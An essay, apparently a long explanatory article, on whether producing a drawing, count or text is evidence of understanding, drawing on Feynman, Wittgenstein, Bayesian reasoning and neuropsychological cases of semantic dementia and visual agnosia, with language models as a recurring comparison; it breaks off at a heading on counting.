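# Does producing a drawing, a count or a text show that its maker understands it?

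## Producing, recognising and understanding

Nobody can see another person's understanding, so people infer it from what the other person does. A teacher asks for an essay, a neurologist asks a patient to draw a clock, or a parent listens to a child count the stairs, and if the result is right, they conclude that its maker understands what it represents. This conclusion is usually correct for healthy adults. But neurologists have described patients who draw objects they cannot recognise, and psychologists have described children who recite numbers well before they can count out four spoons. Since the early 2020s, computer programs called language models have also written essays, poems and mathematical proofs on request. Whether their text shows understanding depends largely on what counts as evidence of understanding, a question that also arises for the patients and children.

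Four abilities are easy to run together here, and a haiku will serve to separate them. In English a haiku is usually a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, which by tradition hints at a season and sets two images side by side. Suppose a pupil recites Bashō's poem about the frog and the old pond because she has it by heart. That is reproduction: she repeats a representation that she has in view or in memory. If she writes a haiku of her own about a bus stop in November, that is generation, since she has made a representation that she did not simply copy. If she picks out the one haiku on a page of limericks, that is recognition. Conceptual understanding is the ability to use the concept correctly across varied and new tasks, and to find out whether she has it one might show her this:

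> eggs, milk, two onions
> a packet of frozen peas
> bread if they have some

A shopping list can have the right number of syllables for a haiku. A pupil who understands what a haiku is can explain what the list is missing, fix it, and say why an English translation of Bashō with only eleven syllables may be a better haiku.

The boundaries are not always sharp. If the pupil replaces the frog in Bashō's poem with a toad, she has added something, though not much. In reading, Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a continuous series of cases between a person who repeats from memory what he is supposed to be reading and a person who spells out every word. Recognition and generation also lie on a continuum. In *Generative behaviors as key targets for cognitive models*, the Stanford psychologist Judith Fan arranges psychological tasks from choosing among a few options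 to producing something out of an effectively infinite space of possibilities. She wants more work on productive tasks because their outputs carry more information. Two people may tick the same box for different reasons, whereas their drawings of a dog also differ in which features came to mind. She also cautions that a person may leave out a feature because he cannot recall it or cannot draw it, and that systems with very different internal mechanisms may produce comparable outputs.

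A language model writes a haiku by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, of which large models have billions or more. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The developers then usually train the network further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. To write, the system selects a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Many recent models write out a long stretch of working before the answer. This procedure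 does not require a stored poem to look up, but a poem that appeared often enough in the training text can come out word for word. The same procedure can therefore produce both copied and new text, and a reader may be unable to tell which it has produced.

### Feynman's line

People who think that making a thing proves understanding often quote the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The sentence was on his blackboard at Caltech when he died in 1988, as shown in the Caltech Archives photograph *Richard Feynman’s blackboard at time of his death* (1988). According to Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, synthetic biologists, who try to build living systems, quote it more than any other line of his.

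Feynman's sentence has the form "if I cannot create it, I do not understand it", which is equivalent to "if I understand it, I can create it". It does not imply "if I can create it, I understand it", just as "whoever cannot breathe cannot sing" does not imply that everyone who breathes can sing. On Feynman's view, creating is necessary for understanding but may not be sufficient. By this standard, the pupil does not understand haiku if she cannot write one at all, but writing one meets just one requirement of possibly several.

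Even the half that Feynman asserted is doubtful if "create" has its everyday sense. A critic may have read haiku for forty years and explain them beautifully without ever having written a good one. Most mathematicians understand proofs that they could not have found. Feynman probably meant something harder than producing an example but easier than original discovery. Another line from the same blackboard, "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved" (used as the title of Colosimo, 2012), suggests that he meant working out known results for oneself. Nautilus' *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today* similarly interprets the motto as being able to take a thing apart, rebuild it and know where it would break. Feynman was unimpressed by recitation. Scientific American retells his story of a biology class whose students protested that they already knew the background facts he was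 presenting; he thought they had wasted their time memorising what anyone could look up in fifteen minutes.

On that richer reading of "create", the converse of Feynman's line is close to true. Someone who can take a haiku apart, rebuild it and predict which change would ruin it understands haiku, more or less by definition. But one finished haiku doesn't show that its maker can do all this, so it still doesn't show that the maker understands haiku.

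OpenAI's 2016 post *Generative models* quoted Feynman's line, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", as the intuition behind training neural networks to produce data like the data they have seen, which at the time were chiefly images. OpenAI hoped that such training would give computers an understanding of the world. The quotation alone does not support that hope, because it implies that whoever understands a thing can create it, and the hope needs the converse, that whoever can create a thing understands it. OpenAI also made an argument from compression. A collection of 1.2 million small pictures takes up about 200 gigabytes, while the network had room for about 100 megabytes, some two thousand times less, so it could not store the pictures and had to pick up regularities in them. This is a decent argument against wholesale copying, though a network could still store a few frequent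 items exactly while compressing the rest. It is weaker as an argument for understanding, because some regularities are shallow. OpenAI's own first example is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

### Why checking is normally easier than producing

The inference is appealing partly because producing something is often harder than recognising it. *Generating vs Recognizing*, an informal forum post, illustrates this with an essay and its outline. A friend who is given both can easily match the headings to the paragraphs. If she is given only the essay and asked for the outline its writer used, she has a much harder job, since many outlines would fit. Similarly, a student who can follow a textbook proof line by line finds it harder to supply the steps himself.

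People who have studied a long list of words can usually pick out many more of them from a mixture of old and new words (recognition) than they can write down on a blank sheet (recall). But even in healthy adults, production can succeed where recognition has just failed, if the circumstances favour it. Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson showed this in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973). Their participants studied words alongside weakly related cue words. They later failed to recognise many of the studied words in another context, then recalled them when given the original cues. This result shows that a natural explanation of recognition's usual advantage is incomplete. On that explanation, recall requires a person to bring candidate words to mind and then recognise the right ones, while a recognition test supplies the candidates and leaves only the second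 step. Anyone who could recall a word would therefore also be able to recognise it.

Computer science has an exact version of the asymmetry between producing an answer and recognising one. Suppose the problem is to decide whether some of fifty large whole numbers, some positive and some negative, add up to zero. Checking a proposed selection takes at most forty-nine additions. Finding one by brute force means going through about 2⁵⁰ selections, roughly a million billion, and every further number doubles the work. (Faster methods exist, but the known ones for large numbers also slow down exponentially.) P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class in which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" within such a bound. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can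 solve the problem can confirm a "yes" without being given a proof. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP problem, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. The classification concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it does not cover everything that people find easier to judge than to make. For example, seventeen syllables are easy to check and nearly as easy to produce, while the classification does not apply to writing a good haiku, because nobody has a formal definition of one.

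A reader commenting on *Generating vs Recognizing* argues that someone with good taste and no technique could in principle write by trial and error, discarding whatever failed to please, but that this would take far too long, so practical creation needs a fast generator. If a producer does work by proposing and rejecting, everything it releases has passed its own test, and a run of good products is evidence that it can recognise good ones. A fast generator needs no such test. A music box, for example, plays its tune correctly every time but has no way to detect a wrong note. Language models practise production from the start of their training, so the human order of difficulty may not hold for them, and researchers have to measure whether they judge answers better or worse than they produce them (the generation–verification gap).

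### What understanding might be

Almost all philosophers agree that a person can have a correct explanation without understanding it, for instance after learning it by rote, but they disagree about what such a person lacks.

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has to copy the numbers from 0 to 9 and then continue without help. If the pupil continues correctly, Wittgenstein argues, nobody can state how far he must get before the teacher may say that he has mastered the system. An imagined opponent objects that reaching the hundredth number is only an application of understanding, and that the understanding itself is a state that produces the correct use. Wittgenstein asks what this state could be. If it consists in having the algebraic formula, the same difficulty arises, because a formula can be applied in more than one way.

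Wittgenstein imagines one person watching another write down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and exclaiming "Now I can go on!" The watcher may have hit on the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or continued it to 41 without thinking anything in particular. Wittgenstein denies that any of these events is the understanding, since the formula could occur to someone who did not understand. The words "he can go on" are justified by the circumstances in which the formula occurs to him, such as his having learnt algebra and used such formulas before.

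Wittgenstein makes a parallel point about a drawing of a cube. The drawing suggests a certain use of the word "cube", but with a suitable method of projection it could also fit a triangular prism. He distinguishes the picture a person has from how the person applies it over time, and adds that it does not matter whether the picture is imagined or on paper. This is a reason to consider how people apply a drawing, as well as the drawing itself, when judging whether they understand it.

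The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), gives a list where Wittgenstein had left things open. Her subject is understanding why something is so, which is narrower than understanding a concept. A person who understands why p is true, where q is the reason, can in suitable circumstances do six things:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
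- conclude that p when she learns that q;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case;
- give q as the explanation when she learns that p;
- give the corresponding explanation in a similar case.

Suppose p is that the shopping list is not a haiku, and q is that it sets no image against another. A pupil who has memorised a good paragraph about the shopping list may seem to have the second ability on Hills's list, and perhaps the fifth. But she will not know what to say about a seventeen-syllable bus timetable. An essay tests one or two of the abilities on the list, and memorising helps least with those that involve similar cases.

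In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Robert Brandom argues that understanding is a kind of know-how, the practical ability to tell which inferences are good. A parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things may be as reliable as a human observer, just as a thermostat may be as reliable as a person who reports that the room is cold. Even iron "classifies" its surroundings by rusting in some of them. Following the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom says that the human differs from the parrot in making inferences. The human treats "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet" and implying "That's coloured", and the parrot does none of this. These need not be inferences of formal logic. Someone who understands "west" and "east" and learns that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can conclude, without any further premise, that Princeton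 is east of Pittsburgh. Nobody can have just one concept, on this view, because having a concept consists partly in connecting it with others.

Language models differ from Brandom's parrot, although they are often compared to parrots. His bird has one response and makes no inferences, whereas a language model trains on text full of inferences and constantly produces them. A better form of the worry behind the comparison appears in a list of positions that Brandom quotes from Sellars. On one of them, which Sellars rejects, what looks like reasoning from content is only association that mimics inference and hides the fact with "stolen 'therefores'". A single text can hardly show whether its maker is reasoning or only associating. We are more likely to find out by asking the maker what follows in cases where familiar associations would lead to the wrong answer.

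Some philosophers think that all these abilities together are still not enough for understanding, because understanding involves conscious experience. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, distinguishes believing something from grasping it. Jane has known for years that smoking is dangerous, but she grasps it, and quits, only when a colleague who smokes develops lung cancer, although her beliefs about the risk have not changed. A student who has already checked every step of a proof suddenly sees how the conclusion follows. Knut Nordby, a vision scientist with no colour vision, wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour could not help him understand the true nature of colours. Bourget argues that conscious experience explains what Jane and the student gain, and what Nordby lacks, better than inferential role does.

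The wider dispute is whether understanding has a feel of its own. In a dialogue in *Cognitive Phenomenology*, one side describes two listeners who hear the same speech, only one of whom knows the language, and claims that the one who understands it experiences something more. The other side replies that this difference is sensory, because a person who knows the language hears the pauses and rhythm differently.

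If Bourget is right, text alone could never be decisive, since it would not show whether any experience accompanied it. Outward signs would still be relevant, because he holds that grasping a proposition improves a person's use of it in reasoning and decisions. But his standard for understanding is very strict. In his view people mostly do not grasp large numbers, only numerals and rules for handling them, which is why 7 × 100 = 700 looks obvious and the same equation in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, does not. By this standard, an accountant who never makes a mistake about millions would grasp them weakly at best. The ability accounts are more useful for deciding what an essay or a poem is evidence of, because abilities can be tested. Whether understanding also requires experience is a real question, but more essays will do little to answer it.

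### From the product to its producer

Understanding differs from the evidence for it, as an infection differs from the fever by which a doctor detects it. Wittgenstein links the two more closely, calling application a criterion of understanding and not just a symptom. But even he remarks that if knowing the alphabet is a state of some apparatus, there ought to be two criteria for it: what the apparatus does and how it is built. With people, we nearly always have to rely on what they do.

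Linguists since Noam Chomsky have drawn a related distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of her language, and performance, what she does with it on a given occasion. Performance can fall short of competence, as when a tired poet miscounts her syllables or a man who knows what a bicycle is draws it badly. It can also exceed competence, as when a pupil copies the answer from a hidden note. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind taxonomy of AI abilities, lists generation, the ability to produce outputs such as speech and text, as one of ten faculties, separate from others such as reasoning, memory and metacognition. It classifies what a system accomplishes and leaves open how. It recommends testing systems on unpublished questions, because success on items whose solutions a system has already seen indicates little about its general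 ability. It also recommends varying the format, for example between multiple choice and open answers, and allowing for the fact that a system may answer the same question very differently on a second attempt.

How much a given product shows depends on two probabilities: how likely it was if its maker understands, and how likely it was if its maker does not. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it acts on the odds by multiplication:

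odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is as likely as not to understand a topic, so the odds are 1 to 1, and the pupil then hands in a correct essay. If pupils who understand the topic write a correct essay 90% of the time and those who do not understand it do so 10% of the time, a pupil who understands is 90/10 = 9 times as likely to write one. The odds become 9 to 1, and the probability that she understands is 90%. But if the topic is a common one and pupils may work at home, those who do not understand it might hand in a correct essay 80% of the time. The ratio is then 90/80 = 1.125, and the probability rises only to about 53%. The same essay, word for word, is weaker evidence in the second case because a pupil could more easily have obtained it without understanding the topic.

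In that second situation, a bad essay would be more informative than a good one. Pupils who understand write a bad essay 10% of the time and the others 20%, so a bad essay has a ratio of 1/2 and lowers the probability that the pupil understands from 50% to about 33%, while a good essay raises it by only about three points.

Two people who agree on how strong the evidence is can still reach different conclusions if they started with different estimates. A teacher who gave the pupil only a 20% chance of understanding (odds of 1 to 4) should end at about 69% after the strong essay, while the undecided teacher ends at 90%.

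When an essay is weak evidence of understanding, an examiner can ask a different sort of question. Suppose the pupil also handles an unfamiliar case correctly, as would 70% of pupils who understand and 10% of those who do not. That answer has a likelihood ratio of 7. Multiplying it by the essay's ratio of 1.125 gives about 7.9, which raises a 50% probability that the pupil understands to 89%. Oral examinations work this way, and Alan Turing appealed to one in 1950 when he defended his conversational test for machines. The ratios can be multiplied only if, among pupils who understand and among those who do not, the essay makes the correct answer no more or less likely. A second essay from the same website fails this condition and adds almost nothing, and ten thousand fluent paragraphs on well-worn topics may add less than their number suggests.

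A teacher can estimate from experience how likely a pupil is to write well without understanding, because she has met many who did. Nobody has a comparable collection of language models known to lack understanding. Anyone judging a model therefore has to ask, case by case, what else could have produced the text: whether the training data contained it or something close to it, whether a shallow regularity would have been enough, and how well the same model does when the task changes slightly.

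## Drawing by patients, children and ordinary adults

A psychologist can control what, besides understanding, could have produced a drawing. She can leave a picture of a duck on the table while someone draws, take the picture away ten seconds before he begins, or show him nothing and say "duck". The three drawings may look similar, but in the first case he only needs to copy the lines, whereas in the last he has to recall what a duck looks like. Healthy adults manage all three well enough that the difference is easy to overlook, but some patients with brain disease can do one and not another.

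### Ducks with four legs

Semantic dementia gradually erodes a person's knowledge of what words mean and what objects are, as the front parts of the temporal lobes shrink over several years. Speech stays fluent and grammatical. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who replies "What's comprehension?" when a doctor asks about his comprehension. These patients also have trouble choosing which two pictured objects belong together, so the loss goes beyond words. Yet most of them can still see clearly, solve visual puzzles and control a pencil until late in the illness.

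In *A duck with four legs*, Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2003) gave six patients the names of 64 things, including animals, birds, fruit, tools and vehicles, and asked them to draw each one. To avoid marking people on artistic talent, they first had eight healthy adults draw the same things. A feature went on the marking list if at least six of the eight had drawn it. For a duck, the candidate features were a body, a head, two legs, webbed feet, a beak and wings. On average, the healthy adults' drawings contained 95% of the listed features and the patients' drawings contained 53%.

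The patients who drew worst were also worst at naming pictures and at matching spoken words to pictures. The correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect, though six patients are very few for a correlation. Clumsiness can't explain this. One patient, J.H., could name only 10 of the 64 pictures, but she scored the full 36 marks, against an average of 34 for healthy people, when she copied the Rey figure, an elaborate abstract design that neurologists use as a test.

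The errors in the drawings followed a pattern. Household objects and tools were drawn without their distinguishing features and looked something like boxes. Animals also lost distinguishing features but gained incorrect ones, so a duck might have four legs. Sometimes patients drew a recognisable picture of the wrong thing, such as a giraffe instead of a kangaroo or a hose instead of a watering can, and sometimes they refused to draw because the name meant nothing to them.

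In a second study, Bozeat and colleagues compared the three ways of asking for a drawing. Three further patients, with mild, moderate and severe loss of knowledge, drew the same items on three occasions. On one, they copied a line drawing that stayed in view. On another, they looked at the line drawing, then counted to fifteen with it out of sight (about ten seconds) before drawing the item. On the third, they heard only the name. If they did not know the word, the researchers gave hints about what the thing did, such as that a duck swims on ponds and lays eggs, but never about what it looked like. This time the researchers marked features as correct, left out (omissions) or wrongly added (intrusions).

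The patients drew best with the picture in view, worse after the delay and worst from the name. Their copying with the picture in view held up as the disease became more severe, while their drawing after the delay and from the name declined. They added wrong features about as often after the delay as when drawing from the name, even though they had been looking at a correct picture ten seconds earlier.

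To find out why patients drew extra legs on ducks, the researchers used the healthy volunteers' drawings to classify each feature by how widely other things share it. Most animals have eyes, most birds but few other animals have wings, and almost nothing except a rhinoceros has a horn on its nose. The patients most often left out features that belong to one or a few things, and most often added features that nearly all animals share. This makes sense if knowledge of ducks overlaps with knowledge of dogs, horses and cows. Every four-legged animal a person has met would reinforce the idea that animals have four legs, so a patient who forgot that ducks have two would naturally guess four. Animals have more visible features in common than tools do, and when the researchers allowed for this, the rate of wrong additions no longer differed between animals and man-made things.

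A four-legged duck therefore suggests that the patient has lost some knowledge of ducks but still knows that a duck is an animal and what animals are generally like. Someone who scored the drawing only as right or wrong would miss this remaining knowledge.

To test whether the patients had simply forgotten the picture during the ten-second delay, Bozeat and colleagues had them copy abstract geometric shapes, which have almost no meaning to lose, after the same delay. The patients' scores fell within the healthy range. On the hardest shapes they were at the very bottom of it, averaging 16.7 against 22, so weak memory may have contributed a little when a picture was complicated. But forgetting would not explain why the missing features were the ones peculiar to ducks, or why extra legs appeared. Alternatively, the disease might damage a store of objects' shapes separately from knowledge of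 what the objects are. Bozeat and colleagues accept that their results can't rule this out, but they think it less likely because it would not explain why drawing declines in step with naming and word comprehension.

Patients with semantic dementia can still copy a picture in front of them because they can do it one line at a time. If the beak in the picture points left, the patient can draw it pointing left and check it by looking up, without knowing that it is a beak. Some patients can repeat a spoken word without knowing its meaning, which seems to be a similar ability. After a delay, nobody remembers every line. A healthy person relies partly on remembering that he saw a duck, and fills in the rest from what he knows about ducks. A patient with semantic dementia fills it in from whatever knowledge he has left.

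Anand and colleagues left out the copying and gave 19 patients only names, so that nothing the patients had just seen could help or interfere. They began with a common animal such as a dog and moved on to rarer ones until the patient repeatedly said he did not know what the animal was. There was a wide range between a good drawing and such a reply, and it is clearest in the work of three patients who drew on several occasions over a few years. One patient's first horse had a mane, pricked-up ears and a bushy tail. A year later the mane was gone and the tail was a single line, and a year after that there was no tail. Another patient first drew a duck with a beak and two legs, but within a year drew it with four legs and a squarish body. One set of drawings included an aeroplane with four wings, drawn exactly like a tiger's legs.

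The evidence is mainly descriptive, since the patients did not all draw the same animals and only three of them provided drawings over time. Still, the decline in their drawings resembles one that other researchers had found when patients named pictures. Over a year and a half, one patient called the same picture of an elephant "elephant", then "horse", "horse" again, and finally "animal". This similarity is a good reason to think that drawing and naming depend on the same knowledge. Understanding also seems to be a matter of degree, since the man who drew the horse with a single-line tail still knew a good deal about horses.

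*Drawing without meaning* (1992), by Franklin, van Sommers and Howard, describes M.H., a successful commercial artist who, at 77, could no longer name pictures of common objects or say which of them went together. According to Chatterjee's *The neuropsychology of visual artistic production* (2004), she copied a Botticelli portrait beautifully, with shading and perspective, and drew a member of the medical staff from life just as well. But when she had only the name of an everyday object to work from, many of her drawings were unrecognisable. Someone who saw only the Botticelli copy would have had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. Unlike the patients of Bozeat and colleagues, M.H. also did badly with simple geometric shapes after a short delay, so poor visual memory accounts for part of her failure. Franklin and her colleagues described her as agnosic, meaning that she failed to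 recognise what she saw. Chatterjee thinks she probably had semantic dementia, which few doctors knew about when she was examined in 1985.

### Copying without recognising

In the usual, narrower sense of visual agnosia, people fail to recognise things by sight even though their eyesight is adequate and they still have the relevant knowledge, which they can often show when they touch the object or hear its name. The German neurologist Heinrich Lissauer distinguished two kinds in 1890. In apperceptive agnosia, patients do not form a proper perception of the object's shape. In associative agnosia, they perceive the shape but cannot connect it with what they know.

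Copying became the standard way to distinguish a failure to perceive a shape from a failure to recognize it. Suppose a patient cannot identify a drawing of a key. If he cannot copy it either, he may not be perceiving the shape. If he copies it accurately, he evidently perceives the shape, and the problem must lie at a later stage of recognition. The test works because copying does not require knowledge of keys.

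Hiraoka, Suzuki and colleagues (2009), in *Visual Agnosia for Line Drawings and Silhouettes*, describe a woman who, after a stroke, could precisely copy line drawings of objects that she could not name. She copied these drawings without understanding what they represented, but she recognised real objects and photographs of them. She therefore still had the concepts of the objects but could no longer get to them from an outline. Such patients are not rare. Holler, Behrmann and Snow (2019) list a number of studies in which people with agnosia did much better with solid objects than with pictures.

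A patient can copy a picture well without perceiving it normally, which makes Lissauer's test less conclusive. H.J.A., an Englishman whom the psychologists Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch studied for years after his stroke, copied an etching of St Paul's Cathedral so well that it could pass for the work of someone with normal vision. It took him about six hours, because he worked line by line. He could perceive the parts of an object but had trouble combining them, especially when shapes overlapped. Humphreys and Riddoch called his condition integrative agnosia. Haigh, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG*, place it between Lissauer's two kinds and describe slow, piecemeal copying as typical of it.

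In *Making Memories*, Metitieri, Barba and colleagues (2013) describe a thirteen-year-old boy, L., who copied the Rey figure in the same way, starting with one corner and adding segment after segment for about twenty minutes. He scored a very good 31 out of 36. When drawing it from memory, he and two other boys with agnosia averaged 3 marks, while four children with brain damage but no agnosia averaged about 18. L. had copied the figure accurately without taking in the design as a whole.

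Nobody could tell from L.'s finished copy how he had made it. The time he took, the order of his strokes and his attempt to draw from memory revealed much more. Judith Fan's caution that very different mechanisms can produce comparable outputs applies here to two people drawing in pencil.

A bad copy has several possible explanations too. In a study of people who had recently had strokes, led by Magdalena Chechlacz, poor copying in general was associated with damage to the basal ganglia and thalamus, deep in the brain, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, and particular kinds of copying error were associated with several different mental impairments. A person who cannot copy may still know what things look like. J.W., one of the two patients of Haigh and colleagues, has apperceptive agnosia, the kind in which copying usually fails, but his memory for objects and ability to picture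 them are intact.

### The man who could not recognise his own drawings

C.K. was studying for a master's degree in history when he suffered a head injury in a car accident in 1988. *Intact Visual Imagery and Impaired Visual Perception in a Patient* (Behrmann, Moscovitch and Winocur, 1994) reports that he named 18 of 60 line drawings, while healthy people name about 57. He called a dart a feather duster and a tennis racquet a fencer's mask, which are reasonable interpretations of some of the parts. He could copy geometric figures without error, but slowly and in an odd order, and he imitated the typeface when he copied a printed sentence. He could not trace the outline of any of four overlapping drawings.

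The researchers then asked C.K. to draw, from their names, 30 of the objects he had failed to recognise. He drew 29 of them recognisably and with ease for the viewer to identify. The exception was a seahorse, for which he drew a horse's head and stopped, saying that he had not seen one for a long time. When the researchers later showed him his drawings, he could not identify any of them.

C.K. had kept his understanding of these objects, and his drawings were good evidence of it, although his case at first seems to be a counterexample to inferring understanding from a good drawing. In a related test he recognised by touch all 23 objects that the researchers gave him, though he had named only 16 of them by sight. He could also define objects from their names, describing a duck, for instance, as having webbed feet and a bill. He had lost the route from sight to that knowledge, so in the terms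 used here, his generation was intact but his visual recognition was impaired.

Drawing alone would not prove that C.K. could picture things in his mind, because other researchers had found a patient who could draw the capital forms of letters with no visual imagery. C.K. had also taken art classes. So Behrmann and colleagues gave him tests that involved no drawing. He correctly judged whether 20 animals had long tails and whether the ears of 20 more were floppy or upright. He also identified the larger of two objects in all 30 pairs when he heard their names, but in only 19 when he saw drawings of them, which is not reliably better than guessing.

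The reverse pattern also occurs. Behrmann and colleagues cite two patients, R.M. and D.W., who recognised objects but could not draw them from memory. *Impaired drawing from memory in a visual agnosic patient* (1992) describes a man who copied flawlessly and could form mental images, but could not draw from memory even the objects he recognised. The two patterns together can't be explained simply by drawing being harder than recognising and therefore failing first, because C.K. could still draw objects that C.K. could not recognise.

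But the two abilities are not wholly independent. Metitieri and colleagues note that H.J.A.'s drawings from memory became slightly worse over the years, perhaps because his faulty perception no longer kept his visual knowledge up to date.

The amateur artist J.R., whom Chatterjee also discusses, had a perceptual agnosia after a stroke and often lost his place while drawing. Once he drew a rhinoceros with five legs. When he had to draw a telephone, he reasoned that it needed a base to stand on, a place to speak into, something to hear with and a wire. This was a fair description, but the method did not work well. An extra leg in a drawing does not by itself show which problem the patient has. J.R. repeated a leg because he could not see how the parts fitted together, whereas the patients with semantic dementia added legs because they no longer knew that ducks have two.

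### Bicycles that could not work

Metitieri and colleagues also asked the three boys in their study to draw a bicycle. One boy, R., left out much of it and said, "I would not ride that bike!" He could tell that his drawing was wrong, although he could not draw a correct one. Many healthy adults draw bicycles that nobody could ride, and a fair number do not notice the mistake.

For *The Science of Cycology* (2006), Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, gave people an outline of a bicycle without its pedals, chain and part of its frame, and asked them to fill in the gaps. Nearly half of a group of students could not do it correctly. Some ran the chain around both wheels, and some joined the front wheel to the back with a rigid bar, either of which would prevent the rider from steering. Cycling experts made fewer mistakes but still made some, and so did people who had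 a real bicycle in front of them during the test.

The students' errors are hard to attribute to poor drawing skill alone, as if they knew how a bicycle works but could not draw one. Lawson's participants had to add only a few lines, and drawing a chain to one wheel instead of two takes no skill. They also did about as badly when she asked them to pick the correct picture from four, which required no drawing.

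A correct drawing is stronger evidence that someone knows how a bicycle is put together than a correct choice among four pictures. Someone who guesses has a one in four chance of picking the right picture, so a correct choice is at most four times as likely from a person who knows as from a person who guesses. Hardly anyone would draw the frame, pedals and chain in the right places by luck. But a wrong drawing has more possible explanations besides ignorance than a wrong choice does, so it was useful that Lawson collected both.

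It is less clear what her participants failed to understand. Almost all of them could presumably recognise a bicycle, say what it is for and ride one. They lacked either a memory of how the parts connect or the habit of working it out. Someone who draws a chain around both wheels might see the problem at once and correct the drawing if asked what will happen when the rider turns the handlebars. By the standard of Alison Hills's list, that person understands something the first drawing did not show. Someone who defends the drawing does not understand the mechanism. I suspect the students included both sorts of people, but choosing between four pictures does not separate them.

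Either way, most people would have expected to do better. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people rated their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets lower after trying to explain how they work. Trying to produce something can therefore show the maker, as well as an examiner, how much the maker understands.

### What a child's drawing of a person shows

In 1926 the American psychologist Florence Goodenough published an intelligence test that needed only a pencil and paper. The child drew a man as well as he could, and the examiner gave no points for beauty but one for each of 51 features, such as a head, legs or fingers, arms attached at the right place, or a head of roughly the right size. Goodenough reported that, among children of the same age, scores had correlations of about 0.75 with the Stanford-Binet, the leading intelligence test of the time.

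Later and larger studies found a much weaker connection. Rosalind Arden and colleagues (2014) analysed drawings of a child by 7,752 pairs of four-year-old twins in Britain. The drawing scores had a correlation of 0.33 with intelligence scores at the same age and 0.20 with scores ten years later. If both scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that a four-year-old whose drawing is one standard deviation above average, better than about five in six, has a best-estimate IQ of about 105. About a third of such children will fall outside the range from 91 to 119, which is hardly narrower than the equivalent range for all children, 85 to 115. Kana Imuta and colleagues (2013) compared a modern version of the drawing test with a full intelligence test and found that it misclassified many children at both ends of the scale.

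Goodenough's explanation was that a young child draws what he knows rather than what he sees. There is good evidence for part of this. In 1972 Norman Freeman and Riet Janikoun showed children a cup with its handle turned out of sight and a flower visible on its side. The younger children tended to draw the handle and leave out the flower. They were drawing a cup in general, which has a handle but no flower, even with the model in front of them.

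A child may know about things he leaves out of a drawing. Around the age of three or four, many children draw a person as a circle with two legs coming out of it, which psychologists call a tadpole figure. These children know that people have tummies and can point to their own. Claire Golomb found in the 1970s that many of them included a body when she named the parts for them to draw, or gave them ready-made parts to put together. They probably had trouble planning the drawing, for example remembering to leave room for a body between the head and the legs.

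Experience with pictures also matters. In 1966, Wayne Dennis compared groups of children around the world and found that their average scores on Goodenough's test ranged from the fifties to the 120s. The lowest average came from nomadic Bedouin children who had seen few pictures. These children cannot plausibly have known only half as much about the human body as the others.

Goodenough's test therefore gives some information about groups and very little about an individual child. A detailed drawing shows that the child knows about the details in it, but a missing neck may mean that the child does not know about necks, has never drawn one, or was in a hurry.

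### With a picture, after a delay and from a name

A copy made with the picture in view shows that the maker perceived the lines, at least one by one, and could control the pencil. It is little evidence that the maker knows what the picture represents, because someone who doesn't know is about as likely to produce the same copy. F.M., the most severely affected of the first six patients of Bozeat and colleagues, could not name any of the 64 pictures, yet she scored 30 out of 36 for her copy of the Rey figure.

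A drawing made after a delay is harder to interpret, because it depends on both memory for shapes and knowledge of the object. It becomes informative when the same person also draws meaningless shapes after the same delay. If he remembers those shapes normally but leaves the webbed feet off a duck, he has probably lost knowledge about ducks. The kind of mistake also helps, since drawing a duck with four legs suggests a different cause than leaving out a leg on one side of the page.

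A good drawing made from a name alone is the strongest evidence of the three, because there is no picture to copy and the name gives no clue to the shape. It shows that the maker knows what the thing looks like, but C.K.'s case demonstrates that the maker may still not recognise it on sight. The drawing also does not show whether the maker knows what the thing is for or where to find it, as Bozeat and colleagues acknowledge. A failure to draw from a name is weaker evidence, because R.M., J.R. and the children who draw tadpole figures all fail for reasons other than ignorance.

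Even someone who draws a thing from its name alone may be reproducing a drawing they have memorised. Plenty of adults learnt in childhood to draw a duck starting with a figure 2, and can still do it without thinking about ducks. The same doubt arises, on a much larger scale, about language models' drawings. One way to address it is to ask for a drawing that nobody has practised. In 1990 the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith asked children between four and eleven to draw a house, an animal and a person, and then to draw ones that do not exist. Nearly all of them could make the ordinary drawings. For the impossible ones, the youngest mostly changed the size or shape of a part or left a part out, while the older children moved parts around or added parts from other kinds of thing, such as wings on a house. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the younger children had a practised routine that they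 could carry out but not yet break into parts. Later researchers found that younger children could make the bolder changes too if they first saw examples, so some of those in her study may only have misunderstood how strange a drawing she wanted.

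## Children who can recite numbers but not count out objects

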